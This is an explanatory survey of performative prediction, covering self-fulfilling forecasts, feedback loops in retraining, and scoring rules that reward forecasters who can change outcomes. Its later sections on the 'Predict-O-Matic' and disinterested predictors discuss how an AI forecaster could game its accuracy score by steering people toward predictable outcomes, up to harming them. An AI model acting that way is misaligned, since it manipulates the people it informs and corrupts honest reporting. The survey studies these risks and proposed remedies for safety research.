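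The gap between the groups has widened from 20 points to 50, so the model seems to have become better at predicting who will survive. The AUC, a common measure of this ability, has risen from 0.62 to 0.75. It is the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, counting ties as half. But overall survival has fallen from 70% to 55%, which means 300 more deaths among every 2,000 patients.

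In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) give a similar hypothetical about radiotherapy for end-stage cancer. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, but their tumours respond better to radiation. A hospital that treats only patients with the best outlook therefore withholds radiotherapy from those who would benefit most.

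### What a change in accuracy means

Van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse a simple setting with two groups of patients and a hospital that used to treat either everyone or no one. A model now decides which group gets the treatment. They prove that if the treatment helps both groups and goes to the group with the better forecast, the AUC can't fall, regardless of how well the model did on past data. In their simulations, harmful policies sometimes raised the AUC by more than 0.1, even with treatments of ordinary strength.

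A rising AUC doesn't always mean harm, though. With the survival rates above, three changes of policy would have these effects:

| Treated before → after | Survival in A and B before → after | AUC | Overall survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone → only A | 80%, 60% → 80%, 30% | 0.62 → 0.75 | 70% → 55% |
| No one → only A | 60%, 30% → 80%, 30% | 0.65 → 0.75 | 45% → 55% |
| No one → only B | 60%, 30% → 60%, 60% | 0.65 → 0.50 | 45% → 60% |

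The first two policies end with identical figures, so data collected after the change can't show that one increased deaths and the other reduced them. In the third case, the hospital uses the model to find the patients who most need help. Both groups then survive at the same rate, so the model's ranking predicts survival no better than chance. A reviewer who looked only at accuracy would withdraw the model even though it had raised survival by 15 percentage points.

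Calibration is more informative here. The model gave group B a 60% chance of survival, but only 30% survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated on past data and stays calibrated once it guides treatment, it has not changed outcomes. Each group either gets the same treatment as before or gets one that has no effect on it. Lost calibration is therefore a sign that the model may have changed outcomes, but not that it did harm, since the helpful third policy would also make group B's forecast wrong. Refitting the model removes this sign, because 30% becomes the new forecast. The theorem also doesn't cover a model that was wrong from the start, like the lender's model that overestimated default risk and then made its estimate come true.

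Acting on a forecast can also hide mistakes permanently, for example when doctors withdraw life-saving treatment from a patient they expect to die. Mertens, King and colleagues (2021) examine this problem for patients in a coma in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* adds that doctors lose the chance to learn even when the patient would have died anyway, because nothing in the record distinguishes that case from a mistake.

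The lost evidence matters more as treatments improve. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 10%. The model predicts a lower chance for people who have had stem-cell transplants. If ECMO later improves enough to save some of them, nobody will notice, because the hospital never tries it on them.

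### Assigning verdicts at random

In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) propose testing whether predictions change outcomes by choosing each person's prediction, such as "risky" or "safe" for a borrower, by coin toss and then checking whether outcomes differ between the two groups. They explain that comparing people by the model's own predictions fails because a good model separates people who already differ, so their outcomes will differ even if the predictions influence nobody.

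If the outcome has probability a₀ after one prediction and a₁ after the other, they estimate that each group needs at least

N = 3.841 × [2(a₀ + a₁) − (a₀ + a₁)²] / [2(a₀ − a₁)²]

people, where 3.841 is the cut-off for statistical significance at the usual 5% level. If a "risky" prediction raises defaults from 20% to 30%, the formula gives 144 people per group. If it raises them only to 21%, the formula gives about 12,500. Even these numbers are optimistic. They put the expected result exactly at the cut-off, so the test would miss a real effect about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it takes roughly twice as many people.

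Gower-Winter and Krempl knew of no dataset built to study how predictions affect their own outcomes, so they used records from a Japanese fashion website that had placed some recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of the page. Placement affected clicks in the men's data but not detectably in the women's. The effect was so small that tests on samples of 100,000 detected it only about half the time. Position on a page is also a rather loose substitute for a prediction.

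The coin-toss test compares averages, so it can miss the effects of predictions that help some people and harm others equally. It is also often unacceptable. A hospital shouldn't use random forecasts to decide who gets a life-saving treatment, and lenders normally can't use them to set interest rates.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomising access to the model instead. Randomly chosen doctors see its forecasts, and the hospital compares the survival of all their patients with that of other doctors' patients. No one receives a made-up forecast, and the trial measures survival rather than the accuracy of the forecasts. Twitter's experiment with Community Notes also randomly chose which users would see notes.

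### Separating a forecast from the facts behind it

Researchers often have only past records. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) explains when researchers can use them to identify a prediction's effect.

Suppose each $1,000 of debt directly adds two percentage points to a borrower's risk of default. A lender's forecast rises by four points per $1,000, and each point of forecast risk adds half a point to the actual risk, because the lender charges more interest when the forecast is higher. Actual risk then rises by four points per $1,000, as forecast. But the records would look the same if debt directly added all four points and the forecast had no effect. Since borrowers with the same debt always get the same forecast, collecting more records won't show how much of the risk came from the forecast.

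Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that if a fixed rule turns a person's features into a prediction, the data alone can't, in general, separate the prediction's effect from the effect of those features. They describe three conditions under which the two effects can be separated.

The simplest source of variation is random noise. If the lender adds a small random amount to each forecast, some borrowers with equal debts will get different forecasts. If borrowers whose forecasts are four percentage points higher default two percentage points more often, each extra point in the forecast raises the risk of default by half a point. The records support conclusions only about forecasts within the range the noise produced. A company may already add such noise for another reason, such as protecting privacy. Replies from AI assistants also often vary at random, so people who ask the same question may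 get different verdicts. A company could learn from this variation if it recorded which verdict each person saw and what happened next.

Predictions that come in categories can also help. If the lender labels everyone above a certain forecast "high risk", borrowers just above and just below the line have almost the same debt but different labels. If nothing else changes abruptly at the line, a sudden jump in defaults there is the label's effect. Statisticians call this comparison a regression discontinuity. Its assumption would be false if, say, borrowers knew where the line was and the more careful ones deliberately stayed below it. The result also applies only to borrowers near the line, unless the label affects everyone equally.

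The third condition is that the forecasting model is more complicated than the direct effect of the features. Suppose the direct effect of debt on default risk is a straight line, but the forecast curves upwards for large debts. Any similar curve in actual defaults must then come from the forecast. This is the riskiest of the three conditions to rely on. If large debts directly raise default risk disproportionately, the method will wrongly attribute the extra defaults to the forecast, and the error may not be detectable from the records.

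Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested these ideas on census data with simulated effects of predictions added. They trained a second model to predict outcomes from people's features and the original predictions, then tested it on outcomes under a different set of predictions. When the original predictions came from a simple fixed rule, including them made the second model less accurate than leaving them out. When the predictions contained a little noise, including them removed nearly all of the error that the change in predictions would otherwise have caused. This kind of analysis requires a record of the predictions, which few public datasets include.

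### Accidents of timing, and matching

Researchers who can't vary the verdicts can look for a change in their format or timing that had nothing to do with the facts. Examples include the first bond ratings in 1909, the finer grades of 1982 and the change to France's voting days. The weakness of this method is that something else may have changed at the same time. The French study checked for this by also looking at parliamentary elections.

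Researchers can also use matching, which doesn't require such an accident. They pair each case that received a verdict with a similar one that didn't, as in the studies of whole posts with and without Community Notes. They must assume they have measured everything that affected both the verdict and the outcome, including any news that discredited the claim.

Researchers must also avoid matching on anything the verdict itself changed. In Boeken and colleagues' Covid-19 example, a forecast affects cases only by leading policymakers to impose social distancing, so among places with the same distancing policy, the number of cases doesn't depend on the forecast. A researcher who compared only such places would conclude that the forecast had no effect, even though it had determined the policy.

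### Verdicts that everyone hears

A forecast on the evening news leaves no unexposed group for comparison. Showing a verdict to randomly chosen people only partly solves this, because people also react to what they think others have heard. Most of the methods above also assume that a prediction about one person doesn't affect anyone else. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that the navigation example doesn't easily fit this assumption. An experiment that sent only a few drivers down the country road wouldn't reveal the jam that forms when everyone takes it.

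When a verdict recurs often, the publisher can randomise occasions instead of people. In the earlier traffic example, publishing an 80% forecast cut the chance of a jam from 80% to 32%. The service could publish the forecast on randomly chosen Fridays and withhold it on the others. Gower-Winter and Krempl's formula, doubled for a good chance of detecting the effect, gives a sample of about 17 Fridays of each kind. This method works only if one Friday's forecast doesn't change how drivers behave the next week, and it is no use for rare events such as national elections.

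When a publisher can't experiment, its mistakes may be the best evidence. In *The Macroeconomic Effects of False Announcements*, Oh and Waldman (1990) studied the US index of leading economic indicators, which is meant to predict the economy's direction. The government first announced each figure from incomplete data and corrected it later, so the correction shows how far the announcement was too optimistic or too gloomy. If production grows faster after overly optimistic announcements, the announcements themselves are a likely cause, because there was no real improvement behind the error.

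The evidence was generally consistent with such an effect. From 1976 to 1988, these errors accounted for over 20% of the fluctuation in industrial production, assuming that whatever caused the errors didn't also affect later production. The apparent effect of FiveThirtyEight's election-night error on betting odds is uncertain for a similar reason.

Changes in timing can also be used to measure the effect of a broadcast verdict if some people hear it before they act and others after, as French voters did. Matching is the least suitable method for broadcasts, because there are no unexposed cases to match. Even the better designs estimate an average over many verdicts, so they can't establish how a single forecast changed a particular election.

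### Performative power

The methods so far measure the effect of a verdict that someone has issued. A regulator may also want to know how much a platform *could* change people's outcomes through its predictions. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, give this quantity the name in their title. For each action the platform could take, such as switching to a new ranking model, they ask how far each participant's data would move from its present state. They average this distance over all participants, and the largest average is the platform's performative power:

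P = max over actions f of the average over participants u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

Here z(u) is participant u's present data, z_f(u) is what that data would be under action f, dist is the chosen measure of distance, and E is the expected value. P depends on which actions, people and outcomes the investigator includes. But because P is a maximum, measuring the effect of any single action on the whole population gives a lower bound on P.

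The definition doesn't require deciding which companies compete in the same market, often a difficult question in antitrust cases. But competition still affects the result. In one of the paper's theoretical models, two firms offering interchangeable services have no performative power, because people can choose the other firm. Hardt and colleagues also stress that power is not the same as harm, and that showing harm needs a separate argument.

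A first estimate comes from an older study of search advertisements. Showing an advertisement in the first position instead of the second added 0.0048 clicks per view, a 21% increase. If one person's advertisements don't affect what another person clicks, the search company's performative power over clicks is at least 0.0048.

In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt then ran an experiment on ordinary searches. They recruited 85 people to install a browser extension that randomly rearranged some of their search results before they appeared. Between September 2023 and January 2024 they recorded 56,971 clicks and analysed 45,625 of them. Almost 99% were on Google.

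Google's first result normally received 43% of clicks. When the extension swapped it with the second, its share fell to 24%, a loss of 44%. It lost 63% of its clicks when swapped with the third. On searches where Google normally displayed a box of shopping results, the first result lost 66% of its clicks when it was moved down one place and the box and advertisements were shown above it. On Microsoft's Bing, the loss from a one-place move was 53%, but that figure comes from only about 1% of the data.

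Whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks, so Google's ranking partly creates the popularity it is supposed to predict. The ranking also reflects real differences in relevance, because the result Google originally ranked first got more clicks in the top position than other results did when the extension moved them there.

The participants were people the researchers had contacted personally, so they may not represent all users. The experiment also assumes that rearranging one search doesn't affect how someone behaves in the next. This assumption is reasonable for small, occasional changes that people don't notice. But if Google permanently put worse results first, users might learn to look further down the page, and the long-run effect could be smaller than the one measured.

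The researchers applied their estimates to the case in which the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own price-comparison service. Suppose a rival service gets 80% of its visitors from Google, and 70% of those visits come when it is one of the top two results. If changing the layout removes about 53% of the visits from those top positions, Google can redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30%, of the rival's traffic.

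The same calculation, reach multiplied by local effect, applies to AI fact-checks only by analogy, because the search experiment measured clicks on a list rather than reactions to a verdict. If an AI verdict makes each reader 30% less likely to share a post, but only 2% of the post's audience sees the verdict, direct sharing falls by 0.6%. An experiment would need a very large sample to detect that difference.

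## Training a model on outcomes it influenced

Companies usually keep a predictive model up to date by retraining it on recent data. If the model's predictions influenced those data, the new model learns partly from the old one's effects. For example, a lender that charges risky-looking applicants more will retrain its model on defaults that the higher rates helped to cause. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) provides a framework for studying this feedback loop in machine learning.

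### The distribution map

Machine learning developers usually assume that the data come from the same source whichever model they choose. Perdomo and colleagues instead use a distribution map, D, which gives the data that would result from using each model. For a model with parameters θ (the numbers that training adjusts), D(θ) is the distribution of people's characteristics and outcomes once that model is in use. The response function R gives one outcome for one forecast, while D covers a whole population and can also include changes in the characteristics themselves, such as applicants closing credit lines to improve their scores.

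A loss function, ℓ(z; θ), measures how badly model θ does on a single case z, for instance by squaring the gap between forecast and outcome. A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ).

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that its use produces. A developer can check for stability by collecting data while the model is in use, training a new model on them and seeing whether it does any better on them. Optimality is harder to check, because those data don't show what would have happened under another model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, since the data that its use produces never contradict it.

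### When retraining settles

Suppose a video platform predicts how long visitors will watch a video, and promotes videos with high predictions. On average, visitors watch for 10 minutes plus half the predicted time. If the platform starts by predicting 0, they watch for 10 minutes, so the retrained model predicts 10. That prediction raises the average to 15 minutes, and predicting 15 raises it to 17.5. The predictions settle at 20, because visitors then watch for 20 minutes and retraining no longer changes the prediction.

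If each predicted minute instead adds 1.5 minutes, the predictions go from 0 to 10, 25 and 47.5, and keep rising. The only stable prediction would be −20 minutes, which is impossible.

Perdomo and colleagues proved a general condition for convergence, which depends on three quantities:

| Quantity | Meaning | Value in the first video example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (ε) | If two models' parameters differ by 1, the data they produce differ by at most ε | 0.5 |
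| Smoothness (β) | If a case changes by 1, the slope of the loss changes by at most β | 2 |
| Curvature (γ) | If the parameters change by 1, the slope of the loss changes by at least γ | 2 |

The slope is how fast the loss changes as the parameters change. The difference between two sets of data is the smallest average distance that cases would have to move to turn one set into the other. Repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

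εβ < γ.

To see why, suppose a developer changes the parameters by a distance d. The data move by at most εd, so the slope of the loss changes by at most βεd. Because the loss has curvature of at least γ, its lowest point moves by at most εβd/γ. If εβ/γ is less than 1, each retraining changes the model by less than the one before. After k rounds, the distance to the stable model is at most (εβ/γ)ᵏ times its initial value. The ratio εβ/γ is 0.5 in the first video example, where the distance halves each round, and 1.5 in the second, where it grows.

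If the loss function has no curvature, even a tiny influence of predictions on outcomes can prevent retraining from converging. Suppose the loss is the prediction multiplied by the outcome, and predictions must lie between −1 and 1. The loss is then lowest at −1 when the outcome is positive and at 1 when it is negative. If a positive prediction leads to a slightly positive outcome and a negative one to a slightly negative outcome, retraining will alternate between 1 and −1 forever.

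### Stable but not optimal

Even when retraining converges, the result may be a poor model. Suppose a yes-or-no event has probability R(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p after someone announces forecast p. Retraining from 0 gives 0.2, 0.32 and 0.392, and settles at 0.5. That forecast is perfectly calibrated, but it has a larger expected squared error than announcing 0 or 1:

| Forecast | Chance of the event | Error from a wrong probability | Error from unpredictability | Total |
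|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

Announcing 0 or 1 misstates the event's probability by 20 percentage points, but it also makes the event more predictable, which lowers the expected squared error by more than the misstatement raises it. For any forecast p, that error is 0.2 + 0.2p(1 − p), which is highest at 0.5, the forecast that retraining produced.

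*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) proved that this can happen when the sensitivity is between γ/(2β) and γ/β (0.5 and 1 here). Retraining still converges in that range, but the model's influence is fairly strong. With a weaker response of R(p) = 0.3 + 0.4p, retraining would again settle at 0.5, and that forecast would have the lowest error.

Perdomo and colleagues also proved that stable and optimal models can't be more than 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the most the loss can change when a case changes by 1. With R(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p, this limit is 0.6 and the actual distance is 0.5. The limit therefore guarantees that the two models are close only when the model has little influence.

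### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split a model's performative risk into two parts. If model φ is in use and a developer is considering model θ, then

PR(θ) = (θ's loss on φ's data) + (the change in θ's loss when its own data replace φ's).

Learning reduces the first part by fitting the world as it is. Steering reduces the second by moving people towards behaviour that is easier to predict. In the example above, the event happens half the time when the announced forecast is 0.5, so a forecast of 0 would have a squared error of 0.5 on the existing data, twice that of the current forecast. But announcing 0 would make the event less likely, which would lower the error from 0.5 to 0.2.

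A developer who tested the forecast of 0 on past data would reject it. Retraining has the same limitation, because the developer chooses each new model using only data from the previous one. The new model may still change people's behaviour, but the developer doesn't choose it for that effect. A developer who minimises performative risk, by contrast, will steer people's behaviour whenever that lowers the error, and a company with more performative power has more scope to do so.

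Finding the optimal model usually requires trying models that aren't stable. Suppose a forecaster announces 0.4 for a while and the event happens 44% of the time, then announces 0.6 and it happens 56% of the time. A straight line through these results gives R(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p, which implies that announcing 0 or 1 would be best. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a more general version of this method, in which the developer fits a model of people's responses and then chooses the predictor that should do best. The fitted model may be wrong, however, because responses that follow a straight line between 0.4 and 0.6 may not do so near 0.

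### Weaker assumptions

The original theorem assumes that a small change in the model's parameters causes only a small change in the data. But people rarely see a model's parameters, and two neural networks with very different parameters can make the same predictions. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) therefore assumes that the data depend on the model's predictions rather than its parameters.

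Cutoffs for action, such as the one in the earlier warning example, are a more serious problem because outcomes change abruptly at the cutoff. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), Gabriele Farina and Juan Carlos Perdomo call the early theory's restrictions on how a model can influence outcomes "patently false in practice", citing evidence from medicine, education and online search. When influence is strong, a single stable model may not exist. Even if one does, finding it can be as hard as solving a class of problems with no known efficient general method.

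In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) avoid this difficulty by choosing at random among the models that a "no-regret" algorithm has produced. The average loss of such an algorithm is, in the long run, no worse than that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. They prove that the resulting mixture of models is stable, however people respond.

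For some losses, retraining on all past data is such an algorithm. Suppose an event always happens if the forecast is 50% or lower, and never happens otherwise. If the model is retrained on only the latest outcome, its forecast alternates between 0 and 1. If it starts with a forecast of 1 and is retrained on every outcome so far, its next forecasts are 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2 and 3/5, and later ones approach 1/2. The mixture of these forecasts is stable in the sense that no fixed forecast would have done better on the outcomes it produced, but nearly every forecast is wrong by about 50 percentage points.

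The method may also require releasing many models. A large platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. In their paper on minimal deployments, Farina and Perdomo give a faster procedure, which needs roughly d × log(1/e) releases to get within e of stability, where d is the number of parameters. Cutting e to a tenth adds a fixed number of releases rather than multiplying the total. They also prove that in the worst case no method can do much better when high accuracy is required. This number of releases is practical for a scoring formula with ten parameters, but not for a neural network with millions.

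### Slow reactions and several models

The basic framework assumes people finish reacting before the developer retrains. Drivers may adjust to a navigation service within hours, but loan applicants may take years to change their finances. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a version by Gavin Brown and colleagues in which the data depend on past conditions as well as the current model.

Suppose only half of the video platform's visitors respond to each new prediction, while the rest behave as they did in the previous round. After the platform predicts 10 minutes, the average rises to 12.5 instead of 15. It rises to about 14.4 after the next retraining. The predictions still settle at 20 minutes, but more slowly.

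Slow reactions can also prevent wild swings. In the earlier example of drivers who reacted very strongly, repeated correction moved the traffic forecast from 60% to 35% and then 72.5%. If half the drivers kept to their previous behaviour each time, the forecast would move from 60% to 47.5%, then to about 50.6%, and would eventually settle at 50%.

Several models can be unstable together even if each would be stable alone. Suppose two companies forecast sales of the same product, and sales average 10,000 plus 60% of each company's forecast. If one company kept its forecast fixed, the other company's forecast would converge. But if both start at 0 and retrain together, their forecasts rise to 10,000, 22,000 and 36,400, and keep growing. Farina and Perdomo note that the original condition for several models to converge becomes harder to meet as the number of models increases. Their own result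 still applies if every company uses a no-regret algorithm and losses are bounded, but it guarantees only that no company could have done better on average by switching to one fixed model.

Real retraining is also imperfect, because each company has limited data. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (2026) proves that small errors don't prevent several models from approaching an equilibrium. If each round of retraining would reduce their distance from equilibrium to a fraction α of its previous value without errors, and errors add at most η per round, the models end up within η/(1 − α) of equilibrium. This limit is 2η if α is 0.5 and 10η if α is 0.9.

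### What retraining tends to select

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Moritz Hardt, July 2026) offers a more optimistic account of strong influence. Hardt divides an outcome into a part caused by the model's prediction and a "stable signal" that would be there whatever the model predicted. For a video, the stable signal might be its quality. Hardt proves that retraining can recover the ranking of videos by this signal even when the model's influence is much stronger, provided the developer limits the size of the predictions.

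Adding a penalty for large predictions can keep them from growing without limit as a model is retrained. Suppose visitors watch one video for 10 minutes and another for 20, plus 1.5 times whatever watch time the model predicts for that video. Under ordinary retraining, the predictions grow without limit. If the square of the prediction is added to the squared error as a penalty, each retrained prediction is half the observed average, and the predictions settle at 20 and 40 minutes. Both are far too low, since visitors then watch for 40 and 80 minutes, but the videos are ranked correctly.

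A platform that needs only a ranking can instead rescale its predictions after each round to keep their overall size constant. If clicks depend 90% on the platform's own ranking and 10% on quality, each round reduces the angle between the predictions and the stable signal to at most 90% of its previous value. The angle falls to a tenth of its original value within 22 rounds.

This result depends on promotion affecting every video in the same way. Suppose the first video would get 10 minutes without promotion and gains 1.5 minutes for each predicted minute, while the second would get 12 and gains only 1. With the same penalty, the predictions settle at 20 and 12. The less popular video ranks first because it responds more to promotion. A signal can also be stable without being good. If people click on sensational titles wherever they appear, retraining will favour those titles.

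Hardt's model also lets developers calculate the stable prediction after two rounds, without any more retraining. In the first video example, the predictions went from 0 to 10 to 15 minutes. The second change was half the first, so each predicted minute must add half a minute of viewing, and the stable prediction is 10/(1 − 0.5) = 20 minutes. The same calculation measures the predictions' influence on viewing, but it can be wrong if viewing habits changed for another reason between rounds.

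Hardt applies the idea to language models trained partly on text from earlier versions. If each version trains on 10% real text and 90% text from the version before, the gap between its word probabilities and those in real text shrinks by 10% a round. But if the developer keeps all the old text and adds new text in the same proportions, progress slows so much that cutting the gap to a tenth requires multiplying the number of rounds by about ten billion. The analysis assumes unlimited data, so it leaves out the risk that rare kinds of text disappear because a finite sample misses them.

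### Tests on real deployments

Almost none of this theory has been tested directly outside simulations. Kehrenberg and colleagues knew of no research that had built a distribution map by deploying a series of models and recording the data each produced. Such a map would cover only the models someone had tried, and collecting the data could be expensive or unethical. Direct tests are scarce even though Fybish and Susnjak's review of the subject included 84 works.

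Most experiments are "semi-synthetic": researchers take a real dataset and add an invented rule for how people respond. Perdomo and colleagues did this with records of 18,357 borrowers. They assumed that applicants could change three of ten characteristics, such as their number of open credit lines, to get a better score. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly, but didn't converge when they responded strongly. Adjusting the model only slightly each round converged in some cases where the theorem gave no guarantee. A real system that doesn't meet the theorem's conditions therefore won't necessarily be unstable.

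In the simulation, a borrower's score couldn't affect whether they defaulted. The experiment therefore tested how well retraining works when people game a model, but not when verdicts are self-fulfilling. According to Kehrenberg and colleagues, many later studies have modeled people's responses in the same way, so the field's experiments provide less evidence about published forecasts than a reader might expect from their number.

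Some studies measure the influence of real predictions. The experiment that rearranged search results found large effects on clicks, and Farina and Perdomo cite data from Wisconsin schools in which students' chance of graduating jumps at the cutoff for extra help. These findings give good reason to doubt that influence is always weak and gradual, but neither study followed a model through repeated retraining. X's Community Writer is a real example of a model that learns from outcomes it influenced, since it learns from ratings of its own notes.

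## Rewarding accuracy when the forecaster can affect the result

Retraining does not account for how the next model will change people's behaviour. A human or AI forecaster trying to maximise accuracy scores may consider how a forecast will change behaviour, and can then score higher by changing the outcome than by predicting it honestly.

### Why proper scoring stops working

A proper scoring rule gives forecasters the best average score for reporting what they believe. Squared error is one such rule, with lower numbers being better. If an event has probability q and the forecast is p, the expected squared error is

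(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first part is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when p equals q. The second part measures how unpredictable the event is, and equals 0.25 for an event with a 50% chance and 0.09 for one with a 10% or 90% chance. If the forecast can't affect the event, the forecaster can't change the second part, so honesty gives the best score. But if q depends on p, a small misreport may reduce the second part by more than it adds to the first. That is why announcing 0 or 1 beat the honest 50% when the response function was R(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p. Hudson (2024) notes in *Joint Scoring Rules* that all strictly proper rules share this weakness, because they give better expected scores when outcomes are closer to certain.

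Much weaker influence has the same effect. Suppose R(p) = 0.56 + 0.2p, so that each point in the forecast adds only a fifth of a point to the event's chance. The only fixed point is 70%, and publishing it gives an expected squared error of 0.21. Publishing 76.7% raises the event's chance to 71.3% and lowers the expected error to about 0.207. The gain is tiny, but a forecaster who cares only about the score will take it and publish a forecast 5.3 points too high.

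In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) considered a smooth response function drawn at random. They proved that, under mild conditions, a best-scoring report strictly between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being a fixed point, and so of being honest. With squared error and two outcomes, such a report can be honest only if the response function is flat at that point or the report is exactly 50%.

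### How far reports can stray

Oesterheld and colleagues also limit how wrong the best-scoring report can be. Their general limit is the strength of the forecast's influence, multiplied by how steeply an honest forecaster's expected score changes with the forecast, and divided by that score's curvature. With squared error and two outcomes, this simplifies to

error ≤ slope of R × distance of the forecast from 50%.

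In the example, 0.2 × 26.7 points is 5.3 points, which matches the error found above. With a slope of 0.2, the error can't exceed 10 points, and the report can't be more than 12.5 points from the fixed point.

To see how large errors typically are, Oesterheld and colleagues generated random linear response functions for events with five possible outcomes. In the 948 runs that finished, the best-scoring report was on average 0.10 from the true probabilities and 0.15 from the fixed point, measured as the straight-line distance between sets of five probabilities. Real audiences don't respond at random, so these figures show that the problem is common in principle but not how large it is in practice.

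For yes-or-no events, a different proper rule can make the error as small as the scorer likes. Under this rule, the penalty for a small mistake grows exponentially with the forecast. To keep the error within one percentage point when the slope is 0.2, the rule must penalize a small mistake near 67% about 28 times as heavily as the same mistake near 50%. With a slope of 0.5, it must penalize it over 4,000 times as heavily. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule with this guarantee must have very uneven penalties, and warn that an AI model trained on one might forecast badly where the penalties are small. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

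When more than one forecast would be accurate, a forecaster may also score better by choosing one over another. In one example, a newspaper's AI system forecasts the chance of a bank run, and a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would be accurate once published. As in the earlier bank example, squared error gives 10% and 90% the same score, but it gives 60% a worse one. The exponential rule gives the best score to either 10% or 90%, depending on which outcome the scorer labels first. Here the scorer could choose the labels so that 10% scores best, but that requires knowing which outcome is worse.

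### The Predict-O-Matic

AI safety researchers call an AI system that only answers questions an "oracle". Its answers still affect the world, even though it sounds safer than a system that pursues its own goals. If its designers reward accuracy, a powerful oracle may favour answers that make the world more predictable. In the worst case Hudson mentions, the system harms people because they are easier to predict when dead.

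Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) explores this worry through a forecasting system built to be as accurate as possible. One passage describes a future of endless oppression as "a nice reliable outcome which minimizes prediction error." The story also describes the opposite danger. In a prediction market, someone who can change an outcome has a reason to bet on an unlikely one and then make it happen, which makes the world less predictable for everyone else.

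*Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* collects possible cases, some of them speculative. In 2017, a previously unknown pollster reported that the musician Kid Rock was leading Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan by 30% to 26%. Users of the betting site PredictIt appear to have faked the poll. The price of a bet on Stabenow fell from 78 cents to as low as 63, and Kid Rock later said he would take a "hard look" at running. Another example is the permanent surname, which governments imposed partly to make people easier to tax and conscript.

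These cases show that people sometimes change the world to profit from a forecast or to make a population easier to track. None involves a forecaster who steered events to improve an accuracy score, so they are weak evidence that an AI would do so.

### Planning and drift

A system could steer the result by considering several answers, predicting what people would do after each one, and giving the answer with the best expected score. It could also start steering without planning to, if training or repeated use reinforced answers that happened to make people more predictable.

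In a comment on John_Maxwell's post *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019), Demski describes how drift could work. Suppose someone often asks the system what they will do next, and tends to do what it says. Their behaviour becomes a little more regular, the system learns the new pattern, and its next predictions make them more regular still. The person and the system arrive at a self-fulfilling forecast together, without anyone having searched for one. Demski adds that the distinction between drifting to such a forecast and searching for one is blurry, because a system that learned to anticipate this process would go straight to its end result.

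The post argues that a predictor would not make self-fulfilling prophecies by default, because it would have no special awareness of itself and would not know its own answer before working it out. One commenter replied that training favours simple models, and that using the same machinery for prediction and self-modelling is simpler. The dispute matters for whether a predictor would plan such prophecies, but outcomes can drift toward predictions without the predictor being self-aware. The AI in Naito and Shirado's fourth study did not learn, but its fixed predictions became more accurate as people adapted. Participants' trust doesn't explain the rise, since their average estimate of the AI's accuracy stayed at about 57.6%.

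Testing for steering is difficult because a model that doesn't steer in a test may lack the ability or experience to do so, and a more capable model trained in the same way might steer. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) calls an incentive for a behaviour "present" if the behaviour would improve performance, "revealed" if a capable enough learner would pick it up from training, and "pursued" if the learner acts on it.

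*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes removing the incentive from training. The predictor would learn from a fixed dataset, and nothing that happened after its release could affect its score. Developers also couldn't choose between saved versions by comparing their errors in use, because that could favour a version that had made the world more predictable.

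This would remove the direct reward for steering, but later datasets could still include outcomes that earlier predictors had influenced, so some drift might continue from one model to the next. If several forecasts would come true, separate software would choose between them using criteria that people had written and could audit. Bengio and colleagues' safety proof also assumes that dangerous predictors are rare among those that training could produce, and that training doesn't make them much more common.

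### Forecasts for each possible response

Another remedy is to ask the forecaster what would happen under each possible response to the forecast. In Boeken and colleagues' Covid-19 example, no single forecast can be right, but a forecaster can be right by predicting many cases if policymakers don't impose social distancing and few if they do. The forecast for the policy they choose comes true, even if the forecasts influenced that choice.

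Boeken and colleagues prove that a causal diagram guarantees that a correct conditional forecast exists if and only if the response in the condition blocks every path that could link the forecast to the outcome. For example, when forecasting case numbers under a given distancing policy, the policy blocks every path if the forecast affects cases only by changing that policy. If the forecast also frightens people into staying home, the number of cases without official distancing still depends on what the forecaster publishes.

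Hidden information can also link a forecast to the outcome among places with the same policy. Suppose officials act on both the forecast and private hospital reports. If they impose distancing despite a reassuring forecast, the hospital reports were probably bad, and cases will probably be higher than in places where an alarming forecast led to the same policy.

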